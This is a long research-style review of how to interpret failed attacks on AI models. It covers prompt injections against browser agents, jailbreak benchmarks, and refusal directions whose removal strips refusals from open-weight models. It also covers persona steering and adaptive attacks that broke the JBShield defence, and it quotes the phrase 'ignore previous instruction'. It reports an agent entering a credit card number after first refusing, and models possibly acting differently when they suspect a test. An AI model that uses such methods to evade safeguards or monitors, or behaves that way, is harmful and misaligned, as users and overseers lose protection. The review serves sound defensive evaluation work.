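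They also used the agents' logs to work out where each attack stopped. For attacks planted in web pages, most of Agent-E's defence successes came when it read the page, because it extracted only the parts relevant to its task. Skyvern 1.0 stopped most of its attacks at the planning stage, where its instructions repeatedly referred the model back to the user's goal. However, the labels for that stage cover both agents that recognised and discarded the injection and agents that were unaware of it, so a defence success isn't always a successful refusal.

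The harness made a large difference even with the same model. With GPT-4o, Agent-E had a defence success rate of 83.8% and Skyvern 2.0 had 42.9%. A tester who attributed every failed attack on Agent-E to GPT-4o's judgement would overestimate how well the model resists attacks in other software, such as Skyvern 2.0.

An agent's incompetence can also help the attacker. Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. It refused at first because the field looked risky, but it didn't notice that it had already submitted the form, so it kept trying. On later attempts it called the field irrelevant, then decided it was necessary, and finally entered the number. If the run had stopped after the first attempt, the log would have shown a sound refusal.

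### When attack wording helps the defender

Some of the web pages in the same study contained no injected instruction or deceptive message, only an inappropriate request, such as one for a credit card number on a form for choosing courses. These pages succeeded about as often as the ones with attack text. For the harness SeeAct, the attack success rate was 50.0% without injected instructions and 49.4% with them. For the text version of Browser Use, it was 41.3% without deceptive content and 36.3% with it.

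These differences are too small to show that attack text backfires in general. But Wu and colleagues found in the logs that phrases typical of attacks, such as "ignore previous instruction", occasionally led the model to reject the unsafe action. The plain traps contained no such phrases. A red team that used only the wordier attacks would have credited the agent with some refusals that an attacker could avoid by leaving those phrases out.

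Jailbreaks can have the same effect. The MLCommons benchmark, whose scoring scheme came up earlier, tests each model on 264 harmful requests, with 24 in each of 11 categories. It sends every request once in plain form and again inside published jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues then compare the two results using the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

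A positive gap means the jailbreaks made the model less safe. Across eight open-weight models, the average gap was 7.57 percentage points, with unsafe responses rising from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and templates were the most effective kind of attack, producing unsafe responses in 35.7% of attempts. Ciphers, direct instructions to override the rules, and small changes to the text each produced them in 12.0% to 14.9% of attempts, not far above the rate for plain requests.

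The gap was concentrated in the three smaller models, which averaged about 21 points. If the overall average weights every model equally, the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak attempts than to the same requests undisguised.

### Why would a jailbreak make a model safer?

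Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations and say their results can't distinguish between them. The published figures do make some more likely than others.

**The models may not have understood the disguised requests.** This would lower the rate of unsafe responses under attack, and it may well explain why ciphers did so poorly. It fits the negative gaps less well, because smaller models should have more trouble with a complicated prompt, yet the jailbreaks worked much better on them. But there were only three smaller models, and MLCommons had used one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate one of the attacks and tune others, which may have widened its gap.

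**The judge made mistakes.** The automated judges are unreliable, as an earlier section explained, but errors that affect both conditions equally can't turn a positive gap negative. To do that, the judges would have to miss more harmful responses under attack or raise more false alarms on plain requests. They could quite possibly miss harmful responses if a model encodes its answer and the judge can't decode it. MLCommons dropped one attack from its analysis because of a problem with the judge, and its human-labelled reference set contained no examples of two of the attacks. People could settle this by labelling a sample of the three models' responses to both plain and attacked requests.

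Robustness can explain a negative gap only if the wrapper makes the model more cautious. A model that ignored the wrapper and looked only at the content of the request would respond the same way with or without it, so its gap would be about zero. The extra caution could be sensible, because wrapping a borderline question in a jailbreak gives the model a reason to distrust the user. It would also fit the result for sexual content, the only category with a negative gap overall and the one with the highest rate of unsafe answers to plain requests. But categories where that rate is already high also have less room to get worse.

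**The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused those, rather than the harmful requests inside them.** This explanation fits the pattern well. All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones. Maple and colleagues note that a model trained this way may reject a jailbreak even when the request inside it is harmless. The benchmark contained no harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so it couldn't test for this.

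A small negative gap may also be due to chance. Each model's score on plain requests is based on 264 responses, so at an unsafe rate of 11%, the margin of error is nearly four points either way. The gap can be negative only if a model answers some plain requests unsafely, and MLCommons had chosen requests that at least two of 12 models answered unsafely in an earlier round.

When a capable model shows a large negative gap, the best explanation seems to be that the model refuses the wrapper. Confirming this would require running the missing half of the experiment, and Maple and colleagues say they may do something similar.

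### Testing the payload and wrapper separately

The comparison also needs harmless requests, sent both plain and in the same wrappers as the harmful ones, which makes four groups. A fifth test checks whether the model can understand the wrapped text at all. The design below is a suggestion, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a team sends 200 requests from each group to three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
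|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain: refused | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful, wrapped: refused | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Harmful, wrapped: attack succeeded | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless, plain: refused | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, wrapped: refused | 4% | 81% | 3% |
| Wrapped text: identified the request | 97% | 96% | 8% |

If the models complied with every plain harmful request they didn't refuse, all three have an ASR of 5% and a resilience gap of −5 points. A conventional report would rank them equal. Two subtractions separate them:

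content effect = refusals of wrapped harmful requests − refusals of wrapped harmless requests

wrapper effect = refusals of wrapped harmless requests − refusals of plain harmless requests

Model A has a content effect of 91 points and a wrapper effect of 2. It refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, whichever wrapper they come in. This is the pattern a developer wants, though the team should try other wrappers before assuming the pattern will hold.

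Model B's content effect is only 14 points, and its wrapper effect is 79. It refuses nearly anything in this wrapper, so an attacker should try a different one. It will also refuse harmless users whose text looks similar, a common side effect of fitting a defence to known attacks.

Model C scores 7 and 1. It rarely refuses wrapped requests of either kind, because it can't interpret them. Most of the failed attacks on it were incidental failures.

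The harmless requests need to resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm, as a genuine password-reset notice resembles a phishing email.

A model that answers a wrapped harmless request correctly has shown that it understood the request, but a model like B seldom answers. The team could instead ask it in a new conversation which of four topics the wrapped text is about, since it may be more likely to answer that question than to carry out the request. This comprehension check should use harmless payloads, because a model may refuse even to repeat a harmful one.

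If the model is tested with a filter, the team should record whether the model or the filter stopped each request, or repeat the tests with the filter off. Otherwise, the filter could have produced all the refusals attributed to Model B.

The design needs to change for prompt injections. An agent should usually ignore instructions in a web page, even harmless ones, because they didn't come from the user. An agent that ignores both harmful and harmless instructions is behaving correctly, so the comparison can't show whether it understood them. The paired tasks from Wu and colleagues are more useful here because the user asks for the action directly. But their pairs remove the attacker's goal and wording together, so a team would still need to vary the wording separately.

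### Did the model suspect a test?

A model might also refuse because the situation looks artificial. Test materials often contain clues that few real attackers would leave. In Rashidi's scenarios, the attackers' addresses included words such as "exfil", "fake" and "spy". One of the WASP attacks tried to change the user's email to an address with "test" in it.

Such details can cause a refusal in two ways. The model may take a word like "spy" as a sign of bad intentions, which is a reasonable but easy response to the content. Or it may conclude that someone is testing it and behave as it expects the tester to want. In both cases the refusal may not carry over to a real attack with a believable address, but the second is worse because it could affect every result in the test.

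Rashidi varied the wording and position of the injections, but not how realistic the scenarios looked. To test whether realism affects refusals, a team could prepare four versions of each attack, combining suspicious or innocent details with a realistic or artificial setting. If the model refuses more often in the artificial setting when the attacker's details stay the same, suspicion of a test is a likely cause. If refusals change only with the attacker's details, the model is probably reacting to those.

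The test could also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that decides nobody can be hurt may comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough, because a model can mention a test without the thought affecting its decision, or react to artificial details without mentioning them. Testers can also compare test results with records from real use. If the model refuses a known family of attacks much less often after release than it did in testing, and the attacks are equally strong, the testers should find out how the model could tell it was being tested.

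## What inside a model produces a refusal?

Testers can learn what a model reacts to by changing a prompt and watching the response. Researchers with access to the model itself can also examine the computation between the two. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, which several studies use, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. Researchers can compare the activations from different prompts, and can change them while the model runs to see whether its answer changes.

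Outsiders can't study the internals of most commercial models, so nearly all the published evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the open-weight models in these studies have fewer than ten billion parameters. One 2024 study included models with up to 72 billion, but the largest model in the other studies has about 20 billion. The findings may not hold for the leading commercial models of 2026, which are much more capable.

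### Estimating a refusal direction

Researchers usually start by looking for a pattern in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

1. They give the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts.
2. They record the activations at one layer and one position, often just before the model starts its answer.
3. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other.

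refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

In an invented model with only two numbers per token, harmful prompts might average (6, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The direction is the difference between these averages, (5, 0), because harmful prompts raise only the first number.

So far this is only a correlation. If the harmful prompts also happened to be longer, the direction would partly reflect length. Researchers test for a causal effect with steering and ablation. In steering, they add the direction to the activations on harmless prompts. If the model starts refusing, the direction is sufficient to produce refusals. In ablation, they remove the direction from the activations on harmful prompts, which in the example means setting the first number to zero. If the model stops refusing, the direction was necessary for those refusals. Any large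 change can disrupt a model, so careful researchers repeat the tests with a random direction for comparison.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues reported finding a direction in the internal activations of each of 13 chat models that controlled refusal, as Derya and Sunar recount in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and did little damage to their other abilities, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. People soon used the removal method to strip refusals from downloaded models, so a refusal in testing is weak evidence about what an open-weight model will do once someone has edited it.

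### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues treated all safety refusals as one kind of behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unqualified professional advice and requests too vague to answer. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, and estimated each direction from 32 prompts of each type.

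They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In Gemma, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs scored close to 0. Directions for safety refusals were more like each other than like the directions for requests the model couldn't fulfil.

Joad and colleagues tested whether each direction belongs to a separate mechanism, in which case adding it should make the model refuse a particular kind of request. They used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding nearly any direction made all three models refuse almost every prompt. Gemma refused all 200 with the hate-speech direction added, and it refused all the harmful prompts and 97% of the harmless ones with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. One exception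 was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen still refusing about half of each group. The choice of direction mainly changed the reasons the model gave.

At these settings, the researchers steered so strongly that the models refused almost everything, which would hide most differences between the directions. But refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together at the weaker settings they tried.

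Removing directions produced a less uniform result. The table gives the share of refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused after the researchers removed a direction:

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Help with crime | 14.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
| Over-refusal | 4.0% | 32.9% | 73.5% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

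The mixed direction worked far better than most of the others, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a component that no single kind captures well. The mixed direction may also have had an advantage if the test contained a similar mixture of prompts. The 1.8% for Gemma is surprisingly low given what Arditi and colleagues had found. It is also hard to reconcile with another result from the same study: removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests.

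Researchers can easily make a model refuse more or less often by adjusting a single direction in its activations, but many different things can move the model along that direction. Finding that the direction was active in a particular case therefore adds little to the fact that the model refused. To explain the refusal, researchers have to find what activated the direction.

### Separating harm from refusal

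*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study earlier steps in the computation that leads to a refusal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature might respond to drugs and another to violence.

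The team identified the features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that most affected refusals in seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that mattered in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama), and those that mattered only in some categories harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore seem to help activate the refusal features.

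They then compared successful and failed jailbreaks, which few other studies of refusal have done. They took harmful requests that someone had reworded to look innocent and had GPT-4o rewrite them so that the harm was obvious again. The table shows how much weaker each group of features was with the disguise than without it:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful jailbreaks** | | |
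| Refusal features | 73% weaker | 40% weaker |
| Harm features | 49% weaker | 10% weaker |
| **Failed jailbreaks** | | |
| Refusal features | 18% weaker | 10% weaker |
| Harm features | 30% weaker | 5% weaker |

In both models, the refusal features weakened about four times as much in successful attacks as in failed ones. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed even when the attack worked, so the model apparently still detected the harm but didn't refuse. In Gemma, the disguise weakened both sets of features, which suggests that it partly kept the model from detecting the harm.

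Developers would fix these two problems differently. They could also take the same measurements on failed attacks. If the harm features are active when a model refuses a disguised phishing request, the model is probably responding to the phishing. If only the refusal features are active, something else triggered the refusal, perhaps the wrapper. Developers could check this with the test described earlier, in which harmful and harmless requests share the same wrapper. If the results conflicted for the same refusals, at least one of the two methods would be wrong.

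This use would need much better evidence than exists now. The models refused only 38% and 42% of the rewritten requests, and the comparison covers only those refusals. Yeo and colleagues also defined the harm features by where they mattered rather than by what they represent, so some may have little to do with harm. The autoencoders were trained on versions of the models from before chat training, though the team checked that they still worked on the chat models.

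Evidence from commercial models is scarce. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to harm-detecting features, which interacted with a refusal feature and drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

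Here the model gave wrong answers without refusing. A red team could log such an answer as a lack of knowledge, even though the same mechanism that produces refusals caused it.

### How persona affects refusal

Other factors can stop a model from refusing even after it has detected harm. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) estimated a direction for a compliant persona, a tendency to behave as an obedient assistant, by comparing the activations of models instructed to be compliant with those of models instructed not to be. They added this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them on 313 harmful prompts.

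Llama's results show why they used three labels:

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The persona almost eliminated refusals, but more than half of the responses were broken or incomplete. A researcher who counted only refusals would have classified all of these responses as compliance. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, then rose to 75.7% when the researchers removed the persona at layer 22. When they removed a random direction at that layer instead, the rate was 32.3%.

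Zhong and Li give more prominence to a slightly better result for Llama, in which removing the persona at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%. But they had added the persona at that same layer, so removing it there mostly undid their own change. The results at layer 22, with the random comparison, are more informative.

They also tried adding the refusal direction along with the persona. Adding it at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%. They conclude that the persona lets the model detect that a request calls for refusal but keeps it from refusing. They may be right, but a simpler possibility is that whichever direction they added last had more influence, since they added the persona between layers 14 and 22.

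Zhong and Li weakened refusals by changing the model's activations directly. Giving the model a new character might weaken them in the same way, which would help explain why role-play jailbreaks work so well, but someone would still have to check whether role-play prompts produce the same pattern of activations. If they do, testers would have a reason to repeat failed attacks under several personas before crediting the model with recognising the harm.

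### When does a reasoning model refuse?

A chat model without a reasoning stage has to start refusing or complying in the first words of its answer. A reasoning model first works through the request in a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) asked whether the outcome is fixed before the trace begins.

They used 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts and four open models. For each prompt, a model wrote up to five separate traces, and then five answers following each trace. StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the traces made no difference, answers that followed the same trace should vary about as much as answers that followed different ones. The team measured the variation by standard deviation:

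| Model | Average score | Variation across all answers | Variation with the trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the variation by 38% to 93%. Some of that drop would have happened even if the traces had no effect, because variation within small groups tends to be lower on average than variation across all the answers. If a model complies in one of 25 answers, for example, the standard deviation is 0.196 across all 25 but averages only 0.08 within the five groups, one for each trace, even though a single answer can't show that the trace mattered. For GPT-OSS-20B, the drop is probably too large to explain this way, and individual prompts give clearer evidence. On one request about identity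 theft, the DeepSeek Llama model refused every time after three of its traces and complied every time after the other two.

To find where in the trace the outcome was decided, the team cut traces off after each sentence and had the models write the rest ten times. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome often depended on the first sentence alone. The model nearly always refused if the trace opened by describing the request as something another person had asked, but often complied if it opened by treating the question as the model's own problem. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the DeepSeek Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned to imitate traces from the same larger model.

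In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies, while DeepSeek documented no safety training for its two small models. The models also differ in size, so the training may not be the whole explanation. The researchers picked prompts where the trace made the most difference, so the outcome would depend on it less for most prompts.

Removing the refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and the models' scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this to mean that refusal is harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models.

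Anyone who studies failed attacks on reasoning models should therefore repeat them. A tester who sent the identity theft request once and got one of those five traces at random would have had a 60% chance of recording a refusal. Even if that refusal was entirely sensible, the next attempt could still have succeeded.

### Predicting which attacks will fail

If a model's activations contain the cause of a refusal, they should also help predict one. The dataset behind *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* is unusually useful for testing this because it includes failed attacks. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and report 10,800 attempts. That is 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total may also include the original prompts with no attack applied.

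The researchers tested five models with between three and eight billion parameters. Most attacks failed, with the typical method succeeding 2% of the time against Llama 3.2 3B, 4% against Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 10% against Qwen 2.5 7B, and 26% against Ministral 8B. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, using equal numbers of successes and failures and only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the test contained the same attack methods as the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for both Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% of the time for Gemma and Qwen.

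The probes described earlier did much worse on attack methods they hadn't seen. Ministral was the exception, with consistently better results on new methods. The researchers say it had no safety fine-tuning, so attacks on it may have less to overcome and may work in more similar ways.

The good results on familiar methods may be less impressive than they look. Suppose attackers use two methods equally often, and one works 90% of the time and the other 5%. A probe that only recognised which method the attacker was using could predict success for the first and failure for the second, and it would be right 92.5% of the time. It would have learned nothing about why the attacks succeed or fail, and would be useless against a new method. To rule this out, researchers could test the probes within a single attack method, where recognising the method doesn't help.

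The interventions mentioned earlier suggest that the probes had picked up something more. Adjusting activations until a probe predicted success nearly doubled the attack success rate. Adjusting them the other way reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety training did. Probes that could capture complex patterns worked better for this than probes limited to a single direction.

Yeo and colleagues' probes predicted better on unfamiliar disguises when restricted to the refusal features. They trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on disguised requests that had fooled the model. The restricted probes classified 85% of those correctly for Gemma and 66% for Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for probes that used all the activations.

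The scoring counted the probe as right when it labelled a disguised harmful request harmless, because the model had treated the request as harmless. The restricted probe is therefore good at predicting that the model will comply, which would help a red team choose which attacks to study. For filtering out harmful requests, the Llama probe that scored 3% might be better, since it labelled 97% of the disguised requests as harmful. It would need a test on harmless requests with similar wording, in case it labels anything unusual as harmful.

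### Does knowing the mechanism lead to better defences?

JBShield, a defence built on this kind of research, checks a model's activations for two patterns, one associated with harmful content and the other with a known family of jailbreaks. It flags a prompt if both are strong enough. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings.

Derya and Sunar re-examined JBShield using adaptive attacks. Against Llama 3 8B, the attacks' success rate averaged 46.2% across five configurations and was 53.4% in the worst. The success rate still reached 30.7% when they included JBShield's second component, which tries to counteract the attacks it detects. Recalibrating the defence with 10 to 50 examples didn't solve the problem, so the weakness appears to lie in its design.

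They propose a replacement defence that measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction at several layers and positions. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt, and the defence flags unusual combinations. Given one of their attacks and one ordinary prompt, it gives the attack a higher suspicion score about 99% of the time. When they attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

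That is a large improvement, and the researchers deserve credit for trying to break their own work. But JBShield's first results were even better, and Derya and Sunar themselves note that others have broken several defences of this kind. The 7% should be treated as provisional until independent attackers have tested the defence. Knowing the refusal direction helped the researchers design both the attack and the defence, so it doesn't automatically favour the defender.

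Instead of watching the activations, developers could edit the parts of the model that produce refusals, if they can find the right ones. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for finding them. Each method ranks a model's rows of weights by importance, where a row is the set of weights that produces one number in a layer's output. The researchers then set the weights in the selected rows to zero.

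A ranking can be consistent across samples of data and still be wrong about which rows a model needs. In the study, ranking rows by their average activation gave almost the same order on a small sample as on a large one, with a correlation of 0.994. But when the researchers silenced the 30% of rows this method ranked least important in Llama 3.1 8B, the model stopped working. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to about 140,000. Perplexity was 66 when they instead chose the rows by combining two attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to the output, although that ranking was less consistent.

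The same thing happened with refusals. This time the researchers looked for rows that favoured compliance with harmful requests, expecting the model to refuse more often once they silenced them. The results for hate speech in Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Rows silenced | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| Chosen by an attribution method | 81.4% |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 27.4% |
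| Chosen by average activation | 12.4% |

The consistent method made the model refuse far less often, so a developer who relied on consistency would have weakened the safeguard they were trying to strengthen.

The random rows are a good control because they rule out the possibility that only the choice of layers mattered. But the successful edit doesn't identify a single mechanism behind refusals. Two attribution methods both produced models that refused more, but shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient and that their tests don't show any set to be necessary. This makes it hard to identify the parts that caused a particular refusal, because another method might point to almost entirely different ones.

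The edits also raised over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate speech and crime reduced accuracy on maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and those for medical and legal advice damaged the model much more. The refusal tests used harmful requests on four models with between one and eight billion parameters, and did not include attackers who adapt to the edits.

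These results give little reason to think that understanding how a model produces refusals is enough to make a defence stronger. It lets researchers change how often the model refuses and suggests new things to monitor, but they still have to attack the resulting defence to find out whether it holds.

Some of the largest interpretability teams, which study the inner workings of models, have also scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work and now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Smith had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

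Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Lindsey doesn't argue that developers have less need to look inside them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore putting more work into monitoring activations directly and investigating why models behaved badly in particular incidents.

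Investigations like these could include refusals. To judge whether a failed attack was a successful refusal, a developer needs good evidence that the model detected the harm and declined because of it, but doesn't need a complete account of the model. The experiments on harm features have come closest to providing this evidence so far. Developers could repeat them on their own large models, using attacks that failed in recent red-teaming, and then check whether the refusals that seemed to depend on harm still occur when a skilled attacker disguises the requests differently.

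## How much does a defence that held prove?

When every attack on a defence fails, the result depends partly on who attacked, what they knew, how many tries they had and how the responses were judged. Changing any of these can turn a near-perfect score into a poor one, so testers have to work out which other conditions the result would hold under.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, that figure describes the people in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat it as an estimate of the survival rate in a wider population. An ASR is also an estimate. The quantity behind it is the probability that an attack succeeds, and a threat model has to define that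 probability by specifying:

1. what counts as a harmful response
2. which harmful requests attackers make, and how often
3. the conditions, such as the attackers' knowledge, access and resources.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

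Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that fails the first requirement. On Llama 2 13B, one method scored 89% and the other 31%. But the first method sampled 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second sampled only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The gap may therefore have little to do with which method is better.

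They also tried repetition without a jailbreak. They sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output more random, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on that model and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but many of those methods may be no more effective than repeating the plain request.

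The rule for combining attempts can reverse a result. Most studies count a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the stricter rule that every attempt must succeed. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the request has a 99.9% chance of counting as broken under the usual rule and a 0.1% chance under the stricter one.

The second requirement fails when the test requests are poor or the judge is inaccurate. The 17-method comparison included ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly did. Judge error can also make two equally safe models look different. In their example, a judge that is 80% accurate on both models produces a measured attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

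They make an exception for red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. The exception doesn't cover refusals, which count as evidence only as part of a rate, so their value depends on the threat model.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record a one-in-twenty event:

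(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a defence holds against every one of a series of independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on an attack's chance of success is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. After 300 failed attempts, that limit is 1%. The true chance may be far lower, but the test can't show that it is.

A low chance per attempt offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

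1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.5%, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 99% chance within 1,000.

If all n attempts have failed, combining the two formulas gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on the chance that an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Upper bound for one try | Upper bound for 100 tries |
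|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2% |

A single refusal therefore proves almost nothing about the next attempt. To lower the bound to 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for each try the attacker gets, or roughly 58,000 for an attacker with 1,000 tries.

Only attempts that tested the safeguard should count towards n. If half of the 300 attempts failed because the payload never reached the model, the upper bound on the success rate when it does arrive doubles to 2%. Sorting failed attacks by cause therefore changes how strongly they support the defence, even if nobody uses the causes to improve it.

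*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from systems with nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was an output filter written in ordinary application code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The table would put the bound at 0.02% per attack, but this attacker learned from its failures, so the attacks weren't independent. A better reason for confidence is that an attacker can't persuade ordinary code to ignore its instructions, although a secret might still get out in a form the code doesn't check for.

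### When attempts are not alike

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects another. Real attempts seldom meet either condition. The next table shows three invented ways for a set of requests to have an average success rate of 0.5% per attempt:

| How the requests differ | Broken after 1 try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
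| Every request has a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| One in ten has a 5% chance, the rest none | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in 200 always works, the rest never | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Testers who try each request once can't tell these cases apart.

Published figures for Claude models fall between the extremes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The prediction for 100 is much too high, probably because some targets were far harder than others.

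The setting matters as well. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With the safeguards on, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

Applying the formula to each request separately doesn't solve the problem, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many requests would be broken after 1,000 attempts. The simple method uses each request's observed success rate, so if all 100 attempts on a request failed, it assigns a rate of zero and predicts that the request will never be broken. Across 12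 combinations of attack, model and judge, the method's predictions were too low by an average of 12 percentage points and never too high. In one case, it predicted that 65% of requests would be broken, but the true figure was 88%.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that an attack's chance of success varies across requests along a smooth curve called the beta distribution. This allows for a small chance of success on requests where every attempt so far has failed, and it cut the average error to 1.7 points. They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

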